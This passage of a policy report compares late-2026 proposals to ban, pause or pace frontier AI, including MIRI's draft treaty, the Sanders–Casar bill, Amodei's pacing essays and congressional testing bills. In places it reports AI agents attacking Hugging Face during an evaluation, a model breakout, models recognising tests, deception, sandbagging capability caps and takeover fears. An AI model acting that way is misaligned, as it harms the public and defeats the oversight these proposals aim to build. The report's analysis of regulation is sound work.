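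MIRI has written the most detailed plan for enforcement, a draft international agreement from November 2025. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under monitoring. The ceiling is a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model, and well below what outside analysts think OpenAI used to train GPT-4. People could keep using existing AI applications that were safe.

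Compute limits would weaken as algorithms improved. If algorithms became ten times as efficient, a developer at the limit could build a model that had previously taken 10^25 operations. The draft therefore also restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect.

Verification matters because the main parties don't trust each other. Governments would track AI chips, and any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to operate in a monitored facility, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. This threshold is very low by the industry's standards, which makes it hard to hide a large training run by splitting it into small pieces. But it also means inspecting universities and small companies that have no interest in superintelligence. Checking research would be even harder, since people can write down ideas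 without using AI chips. The restrictions would last until AI development could continue without the risks they address, which could take decades.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. Sanders's Senate office made this distinction in the title of *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

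The Sanders bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The bill defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The bill's wording changed during September. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later version sets a higher bar by requiring systems to exceed human performance, but it is still much broader than the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which requires superiority on "essentially all cognitive tasks". The bill would ban a system that did better than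 people at 60% of tasks, but the Statement's ban would not cover it.

The pause would start immediately and apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, which is the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It would therefore cover more models than SB 53 does. It would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

This gives a president unusual power over how long the pause lasts. A president could prolong it by leaving posts vacant, or end it by filling them quickly and issuing weak rules.

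After the pause, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that companies would submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycles, with advice from a board of experts. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. But officials couldn't count on being able to destroy a superintelligence if, as the case for a ban holds, nobody can control it.

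People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements, cooperation with allies, and measures such as export controls.

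Some of the support comes from inside the industry. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, endorsed the bill and said the "most likely outcome" of the current path was an existential catastrophe, according to Fortune's *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026), an Associated Press report. The same report described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

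Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry, opposed the plan on the day its sponsors announced it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) considers a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI too broad. He also thinks the plan underestimates how hard it is to benchmark AI, neglects present harms, and contains rules that authoritarians could exploit. However, he told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he says a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps even for years.

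Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. It would allow work on narrow tools and on systems well below the frontier to continue. Developers could build more powerful general systems only after demonstrating "with high assurance" to an independent authority that they had sufficient alignment, control and oversight. Marcus likes this because it gives companies a goal to work towards, whereas only an act of Congress could lift the Sanders–Casar ban.

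Congress can repeal any law, so "permanent" here means that the ban includes no provision for ending it. People who expect the industry to gain influence over its regulator may see this as an advantage, since lifting the ban would take a public vote by elected legislators. Under Aguirre's wording, an agency that had grown too close to the companies could allow superintelligence by accepting a weak demonstration. Marcus's argument is stronger if the main danger is losing useful research, while Sanders and Casar's is stronger if the main danger is a captured regulator.

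Sanders has also proposed a conditional restriction. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI's dangers.

### A narrower ban on self-improvement

In November Casar suggested a smaller measure, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement. He told the podcast *Machine Gods* that it would be an important priority for the new Congress and might win Republican support, Reason reported. He described it as a restriction "until we have better control on the situation", so this ban would be conditional.

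The proposed ban on recursive self-improvement has no text yet. When the podcast's interviewer asked how it would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once without defining it. The ban's effect will depend almost entirely on that definition. Engineers already use AI to write code for the next model, and a rule against that would stop ordinary work at every lab. A rule that applied only when no human took part would be easy to evade, because a company could have somebody approve each step without understanding it.

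Representative Ro Khanna planned a similar measure, the Human Control Over AI Act, in September. It would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties, according to Stan's *Civilizational extinction risk* (2026).

| Proposal | What it would forbid | Who would enforce it | What would end it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Not specified | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in |
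| PauseAI | Training the most powerful general systems | An international agency | Knowing how to build them safely, under democratic control |
| ControlAI's 2024 plan | Superintelligence and some steps towards it | National regulators, then international bodies | Aims to hold for 20 years |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Training above 10^24 operations, and some research | A coalition led by the US and China | Development that can continue without the risks |
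| Sanders–Casar ban | Building or deploying superintelligence | Department of Artificial Intelligence | Only a new act of Congress |
| Sanders–Casar pause | Developing systems at or above 10^25 operations | The same department | A full staff and clear rules |
| Casar's narrower ban | Recursive self-improvement | Not specified | "Better control", which he has not defined |
| Khanna's planned bill | Self-improving AI | Not specified | Federal safeguards |

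### Would the Sanders–Casar bill ban today's AI?

Reason argues that it would. Besides superintelligence, the bill covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits, any of which is enough for a system to be covered. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another concerns circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Others include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and a system modifying its own functions, according to Roll Call. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system, even internally, with criminal penalties for reckless as well as deliberate violations.

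The sponsors' own publicity supports the charge. In their September press release, they warned that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. By that description, current frontier models have at least two of the forbidden traits.

The sponsors could reply that "automate" means doing the whole job without people, which METR's estimate doesn't show. Casar has said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. But the objection about deception is hard to answer this way, because chatbots already mislead people at times and there is no obvious minimum level of deception that would count. Unlike a pause on new development, the ban could also affect models that people already use, because it covers possession and deployment.

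Better drafting could fix some of this. For instance, legislators could define automation by the share of research tasks a system completes unaided, or exempt models already in use. But exempting today's models would also permit the hacking ability that the sponsors cite as a reason to act. Banning the warning signs of superintelligence makes sense if the aim is to stop well before it arrives, but several of those signs have already appeared.

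### Ball's objections and Tegmark's replies

Ball had raised the problem of defining superintelligence a year earlier, before there was a bill. He thought any legal definition would also cover systems that people want, such as his imagined mathematician and lawyer. He predicted that in practice politicians would allow GPT-6 and then ban GPT-7 because it seemed too scary.

Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence and could treat AI like medicine. A company would have to satisfy independent experts with no financial stake that its system wouldn't escape human control or help terrorists make bioweapons. The regulator would turn the company away until it could do so.

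Tegmark illustrated this with thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects. A sensible regulator would have responded by requiring evidence about side effects in general, rather than banning only drugs that cause missing limbs, since the next drug might damage the kidneys. Tegmark wrongly said that thalidomide had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to approve it, and most of the roughly 10,000 affected children were born in other countries. The true history supports requiring approval before sale better than his version does.

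Ball pointed out that Tegmark was now describing a licensing regime rather than a ban, and Tegmark largely agreed. Tegmark, a prominent supporter of a strict aim, would thus pursue it by giving a regulator blocking power, which three bills before Congress already include in some form. Whether licensing amounts to a ban depends on the standard of proof. If nobody can yet demonstrate control over superintelligence, a regulator that requires such proof has banned it for now.

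Ball doubted that companies could provide such proof for general-purpose systems. Aviation regulators ask a manufacturer to show that parts such as turbine blades meet known standards, not to prove that a plane will never crash. Tegmark replied that a nuclear power company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it can start building. But reactor engineers can combine the failure rates of parts they understand, such as pumps and valves, and AI developers have no comparable list of parts.

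Ball's objection is right about the state of the science, but it doesn't settle what the policy should be. Tegmark sees a company's inability to show that a system is safe as the reason to withhold permission.

Ball also expects a powerful regulator to expand into other matters. Companies and professions that stand to lose from AI would press it to block models that cause job losses, for example, and could use it to prevent changes that he and Tegmark would both welcome. He would rather wait for experience and lawsuits to show which harms are real before writing standards.

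Ball has followed that approach himself. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, partly because he doubted that bigger models would soon be able to help cause biological or cyber catastrophes. OpenAI then released o1, a model that reasoned step by step and did much better at biology and hacking. Ball changed his mind about the risk and supported SB 53. In that case the warning came before any disaster, but Tegmark fears that with superintelligence there might be little or no time between the two.

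Tegmark's well-known remark that the United States regulated sandwiches more than superintelligence is slightly out of date, because SB 53 has since taken effect. But the law doesn't require any model to pass a safety test before release.

### Competition with China

Marcus calls the permanent ban "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". President Trump made a broader version of the argument at the United Nations in September. According to Roll Call, he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". (Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI in general.) Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

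This objection is weak against someone who accepts the whole case for a ban. If nobody can control superintelligence, the country that builds it first loses along with everyone else. The objection works if control is possible, or if AI well short of superintelligence would bring a decisive military or economic advantage. The second possibility is a serious problem for the Sanders–Casar pause, because its threshold would stop work on many systems that nobody considers superintelligent.

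The case for a ban implies that stopping in one country isn't enough, because an uncontrollable system from a Chinese lab would be as deadly to Americans as one from California. MIRI says that international agreements are the most likely way to prevent such a system, and that being able to verify compliance makes these agreements easier. Until there is an agreement, the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would bind only American companies. The bill directs the new department to work with the State Department towards an agreement, and Sanders urged Trump to discuss limits with Xi Jinping.

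A pause by the leading country could still give diplomats time to negotiate. If Trump is right about the size of the American lead, Chinese labs would need a while to catch up, and they could no longer learn from new American models. The United States would, however, be giving up part of its lead before China had promised anything. The signature of Zhipu AI's chief executive suggests that at least one Chinese developer sees the danger, but it doesn't commit the Chinese government.

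## Is a speed limit on AI development moderate or strict?

Some rules would let companies keep building more capable AI, but only under certain conditions or only so fast. Whether such a rule is moderate or strict depends mostly on where lawmakers set the limit.

### Conditional pauses

Under a conditional pause, developers keep training new models until a test shows a dangerous ability, such as giving expert help with a bioweapon. They then stop until they have adequate safeguards. In the 2023 debate on pausing AI, the participants who wanted to pause just before dangerous AI arrived favoured something close to this.

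A conditional pause has a clear advantage over the six-month pause that the open letter of March 2023 asked for. A six-month pause ends on schedule even if nobody has learned how to make the models safer, whereas a conditional pause lasts until the safeguards exist. A company that wants to get back to work therefore has a reason to build them, preferably before the pause begins.

Sceptics also have to concede less to support this rule. Someone who thinks AI will never be much help with a bioweapon should expect the test results to stay negative, and the rule to require little beyond the testing. Someone who expects AI to be capable of such help next year can support the same rule.

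The main objection is that people may miss the trigger. A model can do badly on a test because the testers gave it poor instructions or too little time, or because it recognised the test. The test itself can also be dangerous, as Rob Bensinger feared in 2023. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a rule that took effect only after the result would have been too late.

A company may also see the trigger and carry on, since stopping costs it money. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cyber risk and released it anyway. OpenAI may have ignored a trigger, or it may have responded with good enough safeguards, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

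Lawmakers could have outsiders run the tests, and could set the trigger for a pause well below the level of real danger. But a bigger safety margin makes the rule stricter. If the margin is big enough, today's models already fail the tests, so the conditional pause becomes an ordinary one.

### Amodei's two essays

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the idea of a pause "made little sense" in 2023. He questioned what anyone would have done with the extra time. He argued that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

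This is a good argument about alignment research, but the 2023 letter's signatories also wanted time to set up regulators, audits and liability rules, work that can be done without a powerful model to study. Three years later, the United States still has no federal law of this kind.

Two things changed Amodei's mind about slowing down. The first was that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. As recently as June, he was proposing a bill on model testing as a first step.

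His September plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. They check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains models, as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.

2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.

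3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. He thinks that even an extra year or two spent advancing alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". This is also a conditional pause, but it depends on the company's own opinion.

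The essay's main addition is an outline for legislation. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to a summary by the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The law would have five elements:

- risk assessments whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as at release

- compulsory testing by the government or licensed third parties, with power to block both releases and internal training

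- embedded evaluators, modelled on bank supervisors

- a waiting period before a company can use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one

- capability thresholds that block training or deployment unless safety and security have kept up

The last of these is a conditional pause written into law. Amodei rejects a pause for the whole industry, but his outline would let an authority impose one on a single company, or on every company that crossed the same threshold unprepared. As written, this goes well beyond the disclosure laws in California and New York.

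The waiting period targets recursive self-improvement. Amodei treats this as a spectrum, in a passage that Häggström (2026) quotes at length in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. At one end is using AI to filter data and make chips run more efficiently, which companies have done for years. At the other is a model building its successor with no human involvement or understanding, which Amodei thinks no company should attempt. He suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially.

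Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. During that time, it won't use a new frontier-advancing model for research to make future models more capable, although safety and security teams can use it. Parekh reported that the company has also postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

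Pacing differs from safety rules, as the policy writer Leicht (2026) points out in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. Someone could want strict safety standards without caring how fast AI improves, or dislike such standards but want slower progress so that society has time to adapt. Leicht distinguishes limits on inputs such as computing power, safety gates that a developer must clear before continuing, and speed limits on progress itself. He would use all three in sequence. Amodei's thresholds are safety gates, and his waiting period is a speed limit.

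### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills

The three frontier AI bills before Congress in early December 2026 all provide for evaluations and blocking power. Each would also create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let states keep their own stronger laws. The table draws on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
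| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Led by | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Federal safety standards | None binding | Applied through licensing | Binding, set by government |
| Licence needed before release | No | Yes | No, but models must meet the standards |
| Power to block models | Yes | Yes | Yes, held by the Commerce Secretary |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
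| Limit on capability growth | No | No | Yes, if the regulator requires one |

MONITOR would create a licensing system, which makes it look like the biggest change. But Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, so the practical change at release might be modest.

The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier, because evaluators would test models before companies deployed them internally. This would cover much of the gap California's law leaves for internal models. The Act might still miss a breakout like the one in July, since an evaluation can come before any deployment.

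Only the SAFE AI Act allows for a speed limit, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could impose. The center could also require set levels of meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill does not specify a rate for the speed limit, so a cautious regulator could bring progress close to a stop, while a relaxed one might never impose a limit.

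Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those parts would start in July 2028. Amodei's 6 to 12 months, counted from September 2026, end by September 2027. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, so for the first year and a half the government would have a drastic power without most of the testing that should inform its use.

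### What a speed limit could measure

A speed limit needs a measure of speed, and each of the obvious candidates has serious problems.

Compute is easy to count, and legislators already rely on it, but it has become a poor measure of a model's ability. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, often far fewer. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report. A cap at California's threshold of 10^26 operations would not have blocked any of these models.

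A regulator could instead limit the share of its chips that a company uses for research. Leicht noted that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested Meta might move computing power from research to running its products. Leicht thinks companies could game such limits fairly easily. A company could also move the chips back later, which would produce a sudden burst of progress.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a subtler measure in November. During pretraining, before a language model learns to hold a conversation or solve problems, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so better prediction means lower loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.69 means the model typically gave the right token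 a probability of about one half.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. He expects more transformative abilities as the log of perplexity falls to about 0.68–0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His proposal is therefore another conditional pause, triggered by a numerical limit.

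Loss per token is hard to compare between companies. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so each token is easier to predict. A fixed limit would therefore make Anthropic's models look more advanced than they are (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would mostly fix this.

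A harder problem is that loss doesn't measure the gains made after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to reward a model for good answers or completed tasks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored only 137 on a composite measure of capability, against o3's 149. A falling cap on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Limiting only pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely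 to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A developer could build a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to every Z in the test text, and because −log 0 is infinite, its perplexity would be infinite, the worst possible score. Auditors would spot this trick at once, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from ordinary engineering choices.

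Larsen and colleagues also worry about overhang, the progress that companies store up while a limit holds. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms, and anyone who broke the limit or waited until it ended could use them all at once. Even so, they support the proposal because they think a flawed standard would still gain time and developers could improve it later. Their preferred version would also restrict research on pretraining algorithms.

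Benchmark scores do reflect reinforcement learning, because testers can measure the finished model. But *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that many benchmarks have become obsolete. Once models score close to 100%, their scores can barely rise, however fast their ability grows. A cap would also make companies near it want low scores instead of the usual high ones, and it's easier to make a model fail a test than pass it.

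The share of research done by AI comes closest to what Amodei fears. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking it, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how a company allocates its compute. But the companies hold most of the data. When the evaluator METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, but it described much of the redacted evidence as open to several interpretations.

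Even perfect data could mislead a regulator, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the law lets none of three measures rise by more than 25% in a year:

| Invented lab | January | December | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute of newest model (operations) | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 0% |
| Benchmark score | 60% | 72% | 20% |
| Share of research work done by AI | 80% | 95% | 19% |

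The lab has complied with every limit. But suppose AI finishes its share of the work almost instantly, so the speed of research depends only on the remaining human work. In January people did 20% of the work, so research could go at most 1/0.20 = 5 times as fast as it would without AI. In December they did 5%, so the maximum was 1/0.05 = 20 times as fast. The potential speed of research therefore quadrupled in a year, even though all three measures looked modest.

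Real gains would be smaller, because experiments take time and chips are scarce. Still, the human share fell by 75% in this example, and the regulator would do better to limit how fast it may shrink.

A waiting period avoids some of these problems, since a company can't easily fake the date. It also has more effect as AI development speeds up. A 60-day wait is a minor nuisance if a new generation of models takes a year to develop, but it lasts longer than the development itself if that takes a month. The regulator still has to decide which models are "significantly" more capable and which research makes future models stronger. Classifying research could be difficult, because a better debugging tool helps both safety and capability teams.

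### Is Amodei's plan too weak?

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the strategy behind the plan. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices because employees and customers prefer them. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which makes its rivals race too, and that its idea of the top is "woefully inadequate". But he agrees with Amodei that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that companies should stay liable for harm even when they comply with the law.

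Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He defends leading by arguing that the company in front has the most influence over the others, though he concedes that a company in second place would have some too. His argument therefore depends on how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling back, which he does not estimate.

Häggström criticizes the numbers by supposing that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where nobody can stop it. A 14-day wait for each generation would add 84 days. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add 360 to 540 days, which is at least close to the year or two he hopes to gain. Both estimates are generous, because Häggström assumes that all progress stops during each wait, while in practice a lab could keep working with its older models.

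Häggström also thinks Anthropic should stop now, whatever its rivals do, because a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that. Amodei says that if Anthropic stopped, it would lose ground to companies and countries that carried on. He considers even six weeks a lot when the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Parekh.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is harder for Amodei to answer because their timelines are so similar. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November Christiano said AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. If he is right, a law that takes 18 months to start would come too late, and a wait of 14 days per model would add almost no time. Amodei's plan makes more sense if the danger arrives over several years,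 or if the government lengthens the wait when the warning signs get worse.

### Who should set the pace?

Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay, but Karpf (2026) was more critical. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down, and it was preparing to go public while boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. Even if Amodei's worry is sincere, Karpf doesn't think one company's leader should have so much power over the answer.

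The November essay partly answers this objection by proposing that legislators, a government agency and outside evaluators make the decisions. But Amodei would still have helped to choose what they regulate. The weak draft bill that Hashim criticised also gives Karpf reason to examine the company's lobbying as well as the essays.

Opponents can also say that pacing restricts competition. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, and he promises that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". Rivals who agree to develop products more slowly look a lot like a cartel, even if their reason is safety. Parekh reported that Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all backed the September plan within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented. Such quick agreement among the biggest companies could mean that they were all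 frightened or that they all stood to gain.

Whether a speed limit protects the leading company depends on how lawmakers write it. A cap on capability stops the leader first and lets the others catch up. A uniform cap on the rate of growth would tend to preserve the leader's advantage, because companies behind the leader couldn't improve any faster than it did. Amodei's waiting period falls mainly on companies at the frontier, so it looks more like a cap on capability. The SAFE AI Act explicitly allows limits on the rate of growth, and its regulator would have to exempt companies behind the leader to let them catch up.

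Some people who want fast AI progress also support pacing. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) sums up the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Leicht argues that the worst outcome for technology optimists is a panicked government that shuts down a lab or two or nearly nationalises the industry, and that this is most likely if AI advances faster than people can cope with. On his account, a company that dislikes regulation might accept a modest speed limit as insurance against that outcome. However, the limit would offer little protection if it were too weak to prevent the disaster that set off the panic.

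## Would a pause or ban need the moderate measures to work?

A government that ordered a pause on advanced AI would have to find the large computing clusters, learn what companies were training on them and judge how capable the resulting models were. It would also have to hear from insiders when a company lied, order training to stop, and check that it had. Moderate laws help a lot with some of these tasks and hardly at all with others.

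*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists about three dozen measures that a coordinated halt might use. All three authors work at MIRI, which wants a halt. Several of the measures are also on the moderate agenda: compulsory reports on what models can do, outside evaluations, auditors inside companies, and protected channels for whistleblowers. The paper grades the technology behind each measure, giving capability reports, outside evaluations and whistleblower channels the top grade, which means that no technological hurdle remains, and in-house auditors the middle one. Most of the lowest grades go to chip-tracking and chip-monitoring hardware and software, which had no working prototypes in July 2025.

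### Enforcing a pause, task by task

The state transparency laws are least useful for finding clusters. They apply above a compute threshold, so a company has to count its own computing operations, but nobody has to report where AI chips are. Barnett and colleagues think governments could already trace chip shipments through manufacturers and inspect data centres. Chips that report their own location would make this easier, but that technology is among the least ready.

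Smaller clusters are harder to find. Suppose an Nvidia H100 chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or about 3 × 10^21 in three months. A training run of 10^26 operations, California's threshold, would need about 32,000 chips for three months. They would fill a large building and use tens of megawatts of electricity. A run of 10^24 operations, the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement, would need about 320 chips for the same period, and they would fit in a large room. The lower ceiling gives a wider safety margin but makes violations easier to hide.

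Waiting makes the search harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains MIRI's draft, cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that had needed 32,000 chips would need about 1,200 three years later.

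Moderate rules do more to show what a company is training. Incident reporting is partly meant to narrow the gap between what AI companies know and what everyone else knows, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains. The quarterly summaries California receives about internal models also help, but a short training run could begin and end between two of them, so an enforcer would need notice before training started.

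Testing rules help most with judging what models can do, because they give governments a reason to hire skilled testers and build good tests. But a pause based on compute doesn't require judging every model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), another MIRI study, argues that people understand the dangers of AI too poorly for governments to ban dangerous AI directly yet, so governments should instead check that nobody is using chips for large training runs. Tests would still help governments set the compute limit and decide when to lift it. Under MIRI's draft agreement, inspectors could test even permitted models to see whether the limits need to change.

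Insiders may be the best source on a company's hidden training run, and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by the research organisation RAND, warns that such programmes depend on how many people know about the run and how loyal they are. A run on a few hundred chips might need only a handful of people, and California's narrow whistleblower protections would probably not cover most of them.

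The state laws rely mainly on fines, so they would be little help in ordering a pause. The three bills in Congress include powers to block a model, but mostly its release or use, whereas a pause has to stop training. Amodei's outline for a law comes closer because it would let an authority block training inside a company.

An audit could help check that the stop had happened, if the company admitted to having the cluster. But Illinois's annual audits would be too infrequent for this. Barnett and colleagues suggest continuous monitoring of data centres by inspectors or tamper-resistant cameras, which they consider technologically ready.

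A government could also choose a pause that needs almost none of the moderate measures. Barnett and colleagues describe a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. Only a few dozen advanced factories make these chips, and rival states could use satellite images and electricity data to check that the factories had shut. The moratorium would not require anyone to test models or read safety frameworks. Companies would keep the chips they already had, but Barnett and colleagues thought in 2025 that the moratorium might still delay dangerous AI by decades. That looks optimistic now that most new Claude models take fewer than 10^26 operations to train and AI is speeding up the search for better algorithms.

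### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, shows how far one moderate measure would go. It has not become law. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Those that refused could not deploy their systems and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

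The bill has no approval step, although Reason (2025) described it as requiring developers to submit information "for testing and approval". A developer that took part and answered every request could still release a model that did badly in every test.

MIRI published a favourable assessment in November 2025, which gives its author's own views. The author calls the bill a great first step and says that it does not, by itself, prevent the premature development of superintelligence. He or she lists five foundations that it would lay:

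- a proof of concept for compulsory evaluation of AI systems

- technical capacity to assess what AI can do and how dangerous it is

- a precedent for making AI development somewhat more costly where safety requires it

- American oversight bodies, which would give the country more credibility in talks with other governments

- regular reports that help the federal government act effectively

Technical capacity and regular reports would be directly useful to anyone enforcing a pause. The claim about credibility is harder to check but plausible, since American negotiators could hardly ask to inspect Chinese labs if no American official could inspect one in California. The precedent would matter more for politics than for enforcement, and nothing on the list would help enforcers find a hidden computing cluster.

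In the assessment, MIRI's author asks for two changes to the bill. The bill requires the Energy Secretary to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress within 360 days. The author wants that recommendation to explain how the United States would make sure other countries were preventing or managing the development of superintelligence. The author also wants developers to disclose information before they start training a system or using it internally.

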